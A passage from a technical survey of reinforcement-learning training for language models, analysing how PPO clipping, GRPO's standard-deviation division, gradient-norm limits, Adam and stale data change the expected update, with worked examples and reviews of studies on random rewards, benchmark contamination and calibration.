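Clipping moves the learner back toward the sampler in both cases, but by different amounts. Averaged over the two first moves, the update is about $0.049 - 0.080\,b$, where $b$ is the baseline. The update is toward the likely action with a baseline of 0 (0.049) or 0.5, the average value of a group mean (0.009). With a baseline of 1 it is −0.031, toward the unlikely action. Without clipping, the average update would be zero for all three baselines.

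Researchers often describe such shifts in terms of *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. A policy that nearly always picks the same action has low entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes opposite effects to the two limits, which agrees with the example. A low baseline makes more advantages positive, so the upper limit acts more often and entropy tends to fall. A high baseline has the opposite effect. In three training runs of a seven-billion-parameter model, removing the upper limit increased the share of mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, but its average accuracy stayed about the same.

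### Better scores from coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, with GRPO and random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding only certain wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding any response that put its answer in a box by 13.8. Unlike the random rewards, the last two depend on the response, so their true gradients need not be zero.

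Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the probability of a reward was 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1%, though at different speeds. When the probability was zero, the model did not change because all rewards were equal.

The gains did not carry over to most other models. Llama and OLMo models improved little with random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, rewards other than those for correct answers changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

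Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its responses. Before the random-reward training, 65% of responses contained code, although the model could not run it and had to predict the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Random-reward training raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Starting each response with a sentence that announced a solution in Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

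A training signal without information could therefore improve the score by making an already common behavior more common. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping does this, because its upper limit allows larger increases in probability for tokens that are already likely. They tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways: deleting it from the code, enlarging the mini-batches, or shrinking the batch of responses. The last two methods left only one gradient step per batch. Accuracy and the use of code both rose with clipping, but neither rose reliably within 650 steps without it. Runs without clipping differed greatly between seeds, and some reached high accuracy by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but offer clipping as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

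### Three comparisons with different results

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient closely. REBEL fits differences in reward by regression instead of using a clipped objective. Accuracy changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

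Either an average shift or noise can produce such a pattern, and a few runs are not enough to tell which. Oertell and colleagues therefore tested GRPO and REINFORCE on a problem with two actions that were equally good on average. Unlike REINFORCE, GRPO favored the action that was more likely under the starting policy. This result is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on what a language model has already learned.

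Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment of Shao and colleagues with similar settings and found nearly the reverse.

| Source | Random rewards without clipping | Random rewards with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | No reliable gain, large differences between seeds | Gain of about 21 points |
| Oertell and colleagues | Flat (RLOO and REBEL) | Up or down, depending on the seed |
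| Chen and colleagues | Often a gain | Sometimes a decline |

All three used the same starting model but different software and prompts, and Oertell and colleagues also changed the algorithm. The differences between seeds are so large that the table doesn't show that clipping improves or harms accuracy.

The three groups agree that clipping changes what the policy learns on average. Shao and colleagues derive a nonzero expected gradient from clipping, and Oertell and colleagues report that it favors the more likely action. Chen and colleagues find a consistent effect on entropy, which fell steadily in their runs with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so neither a fall nor a rise in entropy guarantees a better model.

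### Whether the effect is large enough

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping acts too rarely to explain the gains. In their runs it affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and about 0.1% on average. They also show that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the objective for one response is on average at least 17 times as large in absolute value as the correction that the upper limit makes to it. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

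That comparison neither confirms nor rules out the explanation of Shao and colleagues, because the bound doesn't show how much of the correction is systematic. With random rewards, the unclipped part can be large for every response and still average zero, since its sign depends on the coin tosses. These random contributions largely cancel, while a small shift that always points the same way accumulates. If the correction were entirely systematic and 17 times smaller than the unclipped part, it would match the accumulated noise after about $17^2 = 289$ independent responses, and a training run uses many thousands. The runs in which accuracy rose without clipping are stronger evidence against the explanation, since they show that a gain does not require clipping.

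Chen and colleagues propose another explanation, based on how often the model is already right. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt are correct. With correct rewards, the advantages of these $n$ responses, before division by the standard deviation, add up to $n(G-n)/G$. Random rewards reduce this sum by a random amount, which they call the damage and whose expected value is also $n(G-n)/G$. Once most responses are correct, the expected damage shrinks as the model gets stronger. They infer that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards.

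But the expected damage equals the whole original signal, so on average none of the signal remains, whatever $n$ is. The formula is also symmetric, so a group with 2 correct responses out of 16 has the same expected damage as a group with 14. The formula can help explain why training is less erratic for a strong model, but not why accuracy should rise.

Their experiments do show gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved with random rewards. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients became extremely large and performance collapsed. With clipping, it improved and did not collapse. Clipping can still serve its original purpose of keeping training stable, whatever it does to the average update.

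### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen models had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

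Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The researchers conclude that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen recall answers it had memorized.

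This explanation is compatible with the one based on clipping. Contamination would explain why the model's likely responses are often right, and clipping would explain why training makes them even likelier. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) identify layers that they believe retrieve the memorized answers. However, they classify a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, so their selection assumes part of what they conclude.

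A low starting score can also make the gain from training misleading. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse when its input is in a chat format, which it had not learned. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to the accuracy it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat the score that a better prompt can achieve without training. If training mainly helps a model handle the format, a large gain in accuracy is weak evidence of new mathematical ability.

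Contamination alone is not enough to produce a gain. Chen and colleagues point out that a smaller Qwen-Math model, which was probably contaminated too, did not improve in the same way. The Llama model that did improve also had contaminated ancestors, so it remains unclear whether contamination is necessary for a gain.

### The starting model and the role of noise

Mao and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they tested on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, saved at different points in its development. Random rewards raised the accuracy of the version from the end of general pretraining by only 4.3 points on average. A version saved after a short further stage with more mathematics and other selected data started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 26.8 points on average. Four of its eight runs produced most of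 that gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Other versions from the same stage gave very different results, with average changes as low as −11.8 points.

To separate the effect of the model from that of its responses, they trained both versions on the same stored responses and random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

| Origin of the responses | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
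|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from both sets of responses. The number of rewarded responses that were correct cannot by itself explain the difference, because it was the same for both learners.

In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the accuracy of one version of the model rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompt can therefore determine which of the model's behaviors the random updates strengthen, even when there is no problem to solve.

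Mao and colleagues interpret such gains as a sign of abilities that the model has but does not yet use reliably. Noise may also play a part, because an expected update of zero does not imply that accuracy stays the same on average. If $F(\theta)$ is the accuracy and $\Delta$ a small random parameter change with an average of zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta + \Delta)\big] - F(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 F(\theta)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta)\big).$$

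The right-hand side depends on how accuracy curves as the parameters change, and on the amount of noise. Suppose a single logit determines a model's accuracy, which starts at 13.5%. Raising the logit by 2 gives an accuracy of 53.6%, and lowering it by 2 gives 2.1%. The average of these is 27.8%, a gain of 14 points with no change in the average logit. If accuracy started above 50%, the same steps would lower the average, so this example does not explain the gains of the Llama model that began at 65.6%.

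Noise of this kind would be consistent with the wide spread between seeds in both the OLMo runs and the unclipped runs of Shao and colleagues. Because of this noise, an average gain in accuracy does not by itself prove that an algorithm breaks the invariance. Proving that requires measuring the average update directly or calculating it, as in a problem with two actions.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, leaves open what causes the random-reward gains because the studies differ in models, prompts and clipping. Isolating clipping's effect on accuracy would require comparing runs with and without it on new problems, using many seeds and the same starting model and prompt.

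## Normalized advantages, gradient-norm limits and adaptive optimizers

PPO's clipping rule depends on the sign of each advantage, but several other common steps depend on the size of the advantages or gradients. Programs divide advantages by their standard deviation, scale down gradients whose norm exceeds a limit, and use optimizers that divide by a running measure of gradient size. A baseline affects all of these sizes, so it can change the expected update even on fresh data, where ratio clipping has no effect.

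### Dividing by the standard deviation of a batch

The usual form of advantage normalization computes $r_i - b_i$ for every sample in a batch, subtracts the batch mean $m$ and divides by the batch standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{(r_i - b_i) - m}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting the same baseline from every sample leaves each normalized advantage unchanged, because the mean shifts by that number and the standard deviation stays the same. This is a stronger result than the original proof's, which shows only that the expected update is unchanged.

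Normalizing advantages does not cancel a baseline that varies by state. Suppose half of a large batch comes from a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time and half from a prompt that it solves 10% of the time, with rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a common baseline of 0.5, every advantage is 0.5 or −0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5. With per-prompt baselines of 0.9 and 0.1, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9 for right and wrong answers to the easy prompt, and 0.9 and −0.1 for the hard one, so the standard deviation is 0.3. The mean advantage is zero in both cases, so normalization only divides by the standard deviation. The two choices of baseline give the same expected update before this division, but afterwards the update with per-prompt baselines is 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 times as large.

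In general, for success rates $p_s$ and baselines $b_s$,

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\big[p_s(1-p_s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(p_s - b_s\big).$$

No state-dependent baseline can reduce the first part. The second part measures how much the baseline's error in estimating the true success rates varies across states. As a value function improves during training, this part shrinks and the updates grow, which has much the same effect as slowly raising the learning rate.

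Rescaling all the advantages by a common factor is usually harmless. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots while varying over 50 details of the algorithm. Normalizing the advantages within each mini-batch made little difference. They varied the learning rate at the same time, so a good learning rate could make up for the rescaling.

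### When a second term shares the objective

Changing the learning rate can't make up for the factor when the objective contains a term without advantages. Two common examples are an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across actions, and a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy. Both have a fixed weight $\beta$. Apart from the overall step size, dividing only the advantages by $\sigma$ is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$ instead. The Q-Prop code had a similar error, in which only one of its two terms was divided.

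To see how far the balance moves, take a prompt with a right answer that earns 1 and a wrong answer that earns 0, and let a logit $z$ set the probability $p$ of the right one. The prompt is a small part of a large batch, so the other prompts determine $\sigma$. The reward pushes the logit up by $p(1-p)/\sigma$. The KL penalty pushes it back by $\beta\, p(1-p)(z - z_{\text{ref}})$, where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the logit of the reference policy. The two cancel when

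$$z = z_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sigma}.$$

An entropy bonus gives the same formula with $z_{\text{ref}} = 0$. With $\beta = 1$, training on this prompt settles at $p = 0.73$ without normalization, at 0.88 if $\sigma = 0.5$, and at 0.97 if $\sigma = 0.3$. Replacing a common baseline with better ones for the *other* prompts therefore raises the final $p$ for this prompt from 0.88 to 0.97.

A weight of 1 is much larger than usual. At a weight of 0.001, which some of the experiments below used, the policy would end up almost certain of the right answer in all three cases. The shift then matters mainly when the answers have nearly equal average rewards, because the difference between them replaces the 1 in the formula's numerator.

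### Dividing within each group

GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so each prompt's contribution to the gradient is scaled by its own factor. A constant added to all rewards in a group still cancels, but the prompts are weighted unequally, and changing the learning rate can't undo that.

For a prompt with success rate $p$ and rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The expected update is then

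$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big),$$

since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts, while REINFORCE raises the average of $p$ itself.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this and show that something similar holds for any group size. Their argument covers every rule in which a response's weight depends only on whether it is right and on how many of the *other* responses are right. Hold that number fixed at $s$, and let the weight be $u_s$ for a right response and $v_s$ for a wrong one. The right responses have total probability $p$ and the wrong ones $1-p$, so the average contribution is

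$$u_s \nabla p + v_s \nabla(1-p) = (u_s - v_s)\,\nabla p.$$

Averaging over $s$ changes the length of this vector but not the line it lies along. So with binary rewards, dividing by a group statistic can change how much influence a prompt has relative to the others, but not what the policy learns from it. The table gives this influence for four rules in large groups, plus one row for groups of eight.

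| Rule | Implied objective | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 2 | 3.33 | 10.05 |
| Divide by variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Average the scores of right answers only | $\log p$ | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Divide by standard deviation, $G = 8$ | close to a mixture of the first two | 1.86 | 2.33 | 2.61 |

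The last row follows from an exact formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). If $k$ of $G$ responses are right, the GRPO update for that group is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the mean scores of the right and wrong responses. Without the division, the first factor is squared. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, so dividing by it can't amplify anything very much. The large-group formula gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 five times the influence of one at 0.5, but with eight responses the ratio is only 1.4.

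Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of objective matters. All these functions increase with $p$, so a model flexible enough to solve every prompt reaches the same optimum under each. They compare the choice to that between two standard loss functions for classifiers, and they see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$. They say the practical effect is hard to predict when there are several prompts and the model or the training run is limited.

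A penalty or bonus of fixed weight also removes the common optimum. With an entropy bonus of weight 1 and groups of eight, the balance in the earlier example is at $p = 0.71$ without division and 0.91 with it. With division and very large groups, there is no balance and the policy moves toward certainty, because $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is larger than the log-odds of $p$ everywhere. A finite group size prevents this, and so does the small constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. For GRPO with a KL penalty, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the equation that the balance point satisfies and proves that the success rate there is higher than the reference policy's.

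### What happens when the division is removed

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They objected that GRPO's per-question division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, whereas normalization over a whole batch scales all questions by the same factor. Dr. GRPO removes that division and also the division by each response's length.

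The second division is worse for the invariance, because length depends on the action. Give A in the two-action example a length of 2 and B a length of 1. The expected update with baseline $b$ becomes

$$0.8 \times \frac{(1-b) \times 0.2}{2} + 0.2 \times \frac{(-b) \times (-0.8)}{1} = 0.08 + 0.08\,b.$$

Dividing by response length turns a constant baseline into one that depends on the action. A higher baseline makes more advantages negative, and a long response is then penalized less than a short one with the same negative advantage.

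Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and tested it on five benchmarks. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. This is good evidence against dividing by length, but little evidence about dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once and the measured benefit was in length.

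Bay and Yearick isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Using the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, each measured over 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, they calculated the share of the total update that would come from problems with a solve rate below 0.1 or above 0.9. In large groups, the division raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In groups of eight, it raises the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%, partly because 44% of the groups would be uniform and contribute nothing.

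They then simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with one parameter of its own, for 150 steps in groups of eight. The quarter of the prompts that started hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. I would not attribute the whole gap to prompt weighting, though.

Dividing by a number that is never above 0.5 at least doubles every update, and larger updates alone would produce more progress on the hard prompts in 150 steps. Fatemi and colleagues calculate that dropping the division makes the advantages in a group with one right answer nearly three times smaller for groups of eight, and up to ten times smaller for groups of 64 to 128. When runs with and without the division use the same learning rate, part of the difference between them therefore comes from the size of the updates.

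Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give another reason to object to the extra weight on rare successes, which is that they may be lucky guesses. GRPO gives a single right answer in a group of 16 an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, compared with 1 for each right answer in an evenly split group. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing would produce four right answers in 16 on average, so a lone right answer is quite likely to be luck.

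They compared several algorithms on a model with half a billion parameters. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, GRPO scored 34.24 and Dr. GRPO 34.23, up from 33.02 before training. RLOO scored 34.75, though its advantages differ from those of Dr. GRPO only by a constant factor of 16/15. Differences of half a point here are therefore probably noise, and the comparison shows no effect of the division on accuracy. Their own method scored 36.61. It gives every right answer the same advantage $c$ and every wrong answer $-c$ times the ratio of right to wrong answers. Davis and Recht's reasoning implies that its objective in large groups is $-c\log(1-p)$, which puts the most weight on easy prompts.

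### The case for dividing

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division as an adaptive step size. The safe step size for gradient ascent depends on the objective's curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes along the way. A standard choice is $1/L$ when the curvature is at most $L$. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, the variance of its reward. Curvature is therefore low for prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so gradient ascent can take larger steps on them.

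The bound that might suggest dividing by the variance holds only at the current parameters, and the curvature can rise during the step. Over a small region around those parameters, the analysis guarantees only a bound proportional to the standard deviation, which is what GRPO divides by.

The proof that GRPO converges faster than REINFORCE assumes that each question has one correct answer, that the policy has a simple log-linear form, and that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal. Under these assumptions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee whenever the average standard deviation of the reward over training is below 0.4. The largest possible value is 0.5, so the condition is easy to meet once the prompts vary in difficulty.

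In experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, normalizing advantages within each prompt worked better for a 1.5-billion-parameter model than normalizing over the whole batch or not normalizing at all. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when some prompts had become much easier than others. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant.

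Ge and colleagues also propose a variant that keeps the adaptive step without changing the objective. It samples each prompt with probability proportional to its current standard deviation. Prompts with a small standard deviation get larger updates but are sampled less often, and the two effects cancel in the expected update. This variant still performed slightly better at seven billion parameters.

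### Rewards with more than two values

With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a group of eight that contains both lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two such groups by at most a factor of 1.51. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, prove this bound and show that it fails for fractional rewards. They trained language models to recommend lists of films in response to Reddit requests, and one of their rewards was the share of human responders who had named the same film. If only one list in a group names a film that anyone suggested, the group's standard deviation is proportional to that film's reward, so the list gets the same advantage whether one responder in 40 named the film or all 40 did.

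In one run with this reward, a three-billion-parameter Llama model broke down after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.6 to 47. The same reward worked well on another model when list length was controlled, so Li and colleagues treat the amplification as a worst case. They also compared group division with batch division for 0/1 rewards in ten combinations of model and dataset, with one seed each. Group division gave a higher share of suggested titles among the top 20 recommendations in six combinations and a lower share in four, with differences ranging from −0.35 to +1.21 percentage points.

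Dividing by the group's standard deviation can change what the policy learns from a single prompt when the outcome being predicted is random. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what happened. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

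Suppose the event has a true probability $p$ and the predictions in a group cluster around $\hat p$ with a small spread $s$. All the responses face the same outcome. If the event happens, each earns the logarithm of its prediction, and the rewards have a spread of about $s/\hat p$. If it doesn't, the spread is about $s/(1-\hat p)$. Raising a prediction slightly changes its average reward at the rate

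$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \frac{1-p}{1-\hat p},$$

which is zero at $\hat p = p$. Dividing each part by its own spread gives

$$\frac{p}{s} - \frac{1-p}{s} = \frac{2p-1}{s}.$$

The prediction $\hat p$ no longer appears in the normalized update. If the true probability is 0.7, the update keeps raising the prediction past 0.7 until it reaches the highest value available, because the division has weakened the heavy penalty for being confident and wrong.

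Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a small simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, and the model could answer with any whole percentage from 1 to 99. After GRPO training, the model predicted 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above it. They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, which had to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

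| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Accuracy here measures only whether the prediction was on the right side of 50%, so it barely reflects the problem. In the gene experiments, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same late step as the other algorithms, although GRPO's reward on validation data had begun to fall early in training. Stopping sooner would probably have given a smaller error. In the simulation, they found that ratio clipping made almost no difference to calibration, even with a very tight limit of 0.001.

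### Limits on the length of the gradient

Many programs also limit the norm, or length, of the gradient estimate $\hat g$ after computing it from the advantages. If $\hat g$ is longer than the limit $c$, they shorten it to length $c$ and keep its direction. This method, called gradient clipping, does not involve importance ratios. It breaks the fourth condition because the parameter change is no longer linear in $\hat g$.

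In the two-action example with a baseline of 2, a limit of 0.1 shortens the update after A from −0.2 to −0.1 and the update after B from 1.6 to 0.1. Without the limit, the rare large updates toward A offset the frequent small ones away from it. The limit removes most of this offset because it shrinks the large updates much more than the small ones. The table gives the expected update for single samples and for the average gradient of 100 samples.

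| Baseline | No limit | Limit 0.1, one sample | Limit 0.1, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.092 |

Training on single samples with a baseline of 2 makes the better action less probable. This effect nearly disappears with batches of 100 samples, because the average of a large batch is close to 0.16 whatever the baseline, so the gradient-norm limit shortens nearly the same vector each time.

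*Stability and Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Clipping* (2021) points out that limiting a noiseless gradient changes only its length, but the average of limited noisy gradients can point in a completely different direction from the true gradient. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) shows that if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_g$, training can settle at a point where the true gradient is not zero. Raising the limit $c$ reduces the remaining gradient from about $\sigma_g$ to about $\sigma_g^2/c$ but does not eliminate it. Using a batch of $N$ independent samples divides $\sigma_g^2$ by $N$, and a good baseline also reduces it. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves that the average step still improves the objective if the limit is large enough relative to the noise.

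Andrychowicz and colleagues found that limiting the gradient norm slightly improved performance on simulated robots, and that the exact limit hardly mattered. This is what one would expect if their batches were large enough that the limit mostly reduced the step size.

### Adam and AdamW

Most large models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adds a gradual shrinking of the parameters. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of its square, and takes a step of

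$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a small constant. The average square of a gradient is the square of its mean plus its variance. A baseline leaves the mean alone and changes the variance, so it changes the step.

In the two-action example with single samples, once $\hat v$ has settled, the average step is 0.89 times the learning rate for a baseline of 0, 0.80 for 0.5, 0.45 for 1 and 0.22 for 2. The average step still points in the right direction, unlike with the gradient limit, because $\hat v$ changes slowly and so scales the updates after A and B by about the same factor. With batches of 100, the four values are 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.91. In a model with many parameters, Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a separate measure of its size, so a baseline that reduces gradient noise more for some parameters than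 for others also changes the direction of the average step.

Adam also cancels some of the factors discussed above. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni et al., 2026) proves that with AdamW, multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves GRPO-style training unchanged if the objective has no KL penalty or similar term and $\epsilon$ is negligible compared with $\sqrt{\hat v}$. The same reasoning applies to any steady factor that all samples share, including the group mean's $(G-1)/G$ and the 1.67 from the two-prompt example. It doesn't apply to GRPO's per-prompt factors, because a single parameter's gradient mixes many prompts and Adam can't rescale them separately.

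The condition on $\epsilon$ is easy to overlook. PyTorch's default is $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement-learning code uses $10^{-5}$. When gradients are as small as $\epsilon$, the scale of the rewards matters again. Fontana and colleagues note that papers often don't report $\epsilon$.

They also find that Adam weakens PPO's ratio clipping. Even after clipping has removed a sample's gradient, $\hat m$ still contains the gradients from earlier steps, so the parameters keep moving in the same direction. $\hat m$ commonly keeps 90% of its value at each step, in which case the leftover movement can total nine times the last step if no new gradient opposes it. The policy can therefore end up well outside the clipping range before the program collects new data.

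## Stale data used without importance weights (2025–2026)

Stale data cause a more direct problem than normalization and adaptive optimizers, which can change the expected update even on fresh data. The proof that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged requires actions sampled from the policy being trained, or importance ratios that correct for sampling from a different policy. Many recipes for training language models provide neither, so the baseline adds a term to the expected update.

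### Why training reuses old responses

Strictly on-policy training has to wait for a batch of responses and their rewards, make one update, and discard the batch. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards can take minutes or hours when a model writes code, browses the web or waits for human feedback. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, describes the same difficulty for agents, language models that act through tools. Agents' episodes finish at unpredictable times, so the machines that generate responses keep using the last version of the policy they received while the learner trains on whatever arrives.

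Importance ratios could correct for the old sampler, but they are noisy over long responses and require the sampler's probabilities. *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO* (Liu, 2026) notes that training data may come from a mixture of models or from human annotators, whose probabilities may be unknown.

Some evidence also suggests that the weights matter little in practice. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with stale data. Removing the importance weights from a GRPO-style algorithm while keeping its ratio clipping made almost no difference. Plain REINFORCE, with neither weights nor clipping, collapsed. They conclude that clipping is what keeps GRPO stable on stale data.

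### The baseline as a push away from the sampler

Write $\mu$ for the sampler and $\pi_\theta$ for the learner. The KL divergence from the sampler to the learner is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \mu(a) \log \frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows without limit as the learner abandons an action that the sampler still uses. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, so the gradient is minus the average score under the sampler:

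$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

Substituting this into the unweighted update gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[r\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] + b\,\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

Training moves the parameters in the direction of this sum, so a positive baseline pushes the learner away from the sampler and a negative one pulls it closer, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) show in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. If the sampler and the learner are the same policy, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The baseline then doesn't change the expected update, which gives a second proof of the original invariance.

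In the two-action example, A earns 1 and B earns 0. Let the sampler pick them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and let the learner be at 0.8 and 0.2, so that the scores are 0.2 and −0.8. The expected update is then

$$0.6\,(1-b)\times 0.2 + 0.4\,(-b)\times(-0.8) = 0.12 + 0.20\,b.$$

The expected update changes sign at $b = -0.6$, and any lower baseline makes the better action less probable. The table also shows where the learner ends up if it keeps training on data from the same sampler.

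| Baseline | Expected update at 0.8 | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1 if A starts above 0.43, 0 if it starts below |

Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as lowering the baseline by that constant. The first row therefore describes a developer who gives the two actions rewards of 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0 and subtracts no baseline.

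The sampler's average reward, $\bar r_\mu$, is a natural reference point for the baseline. Splitting the update into a covariance and a drift, as in the on-policy case, gives

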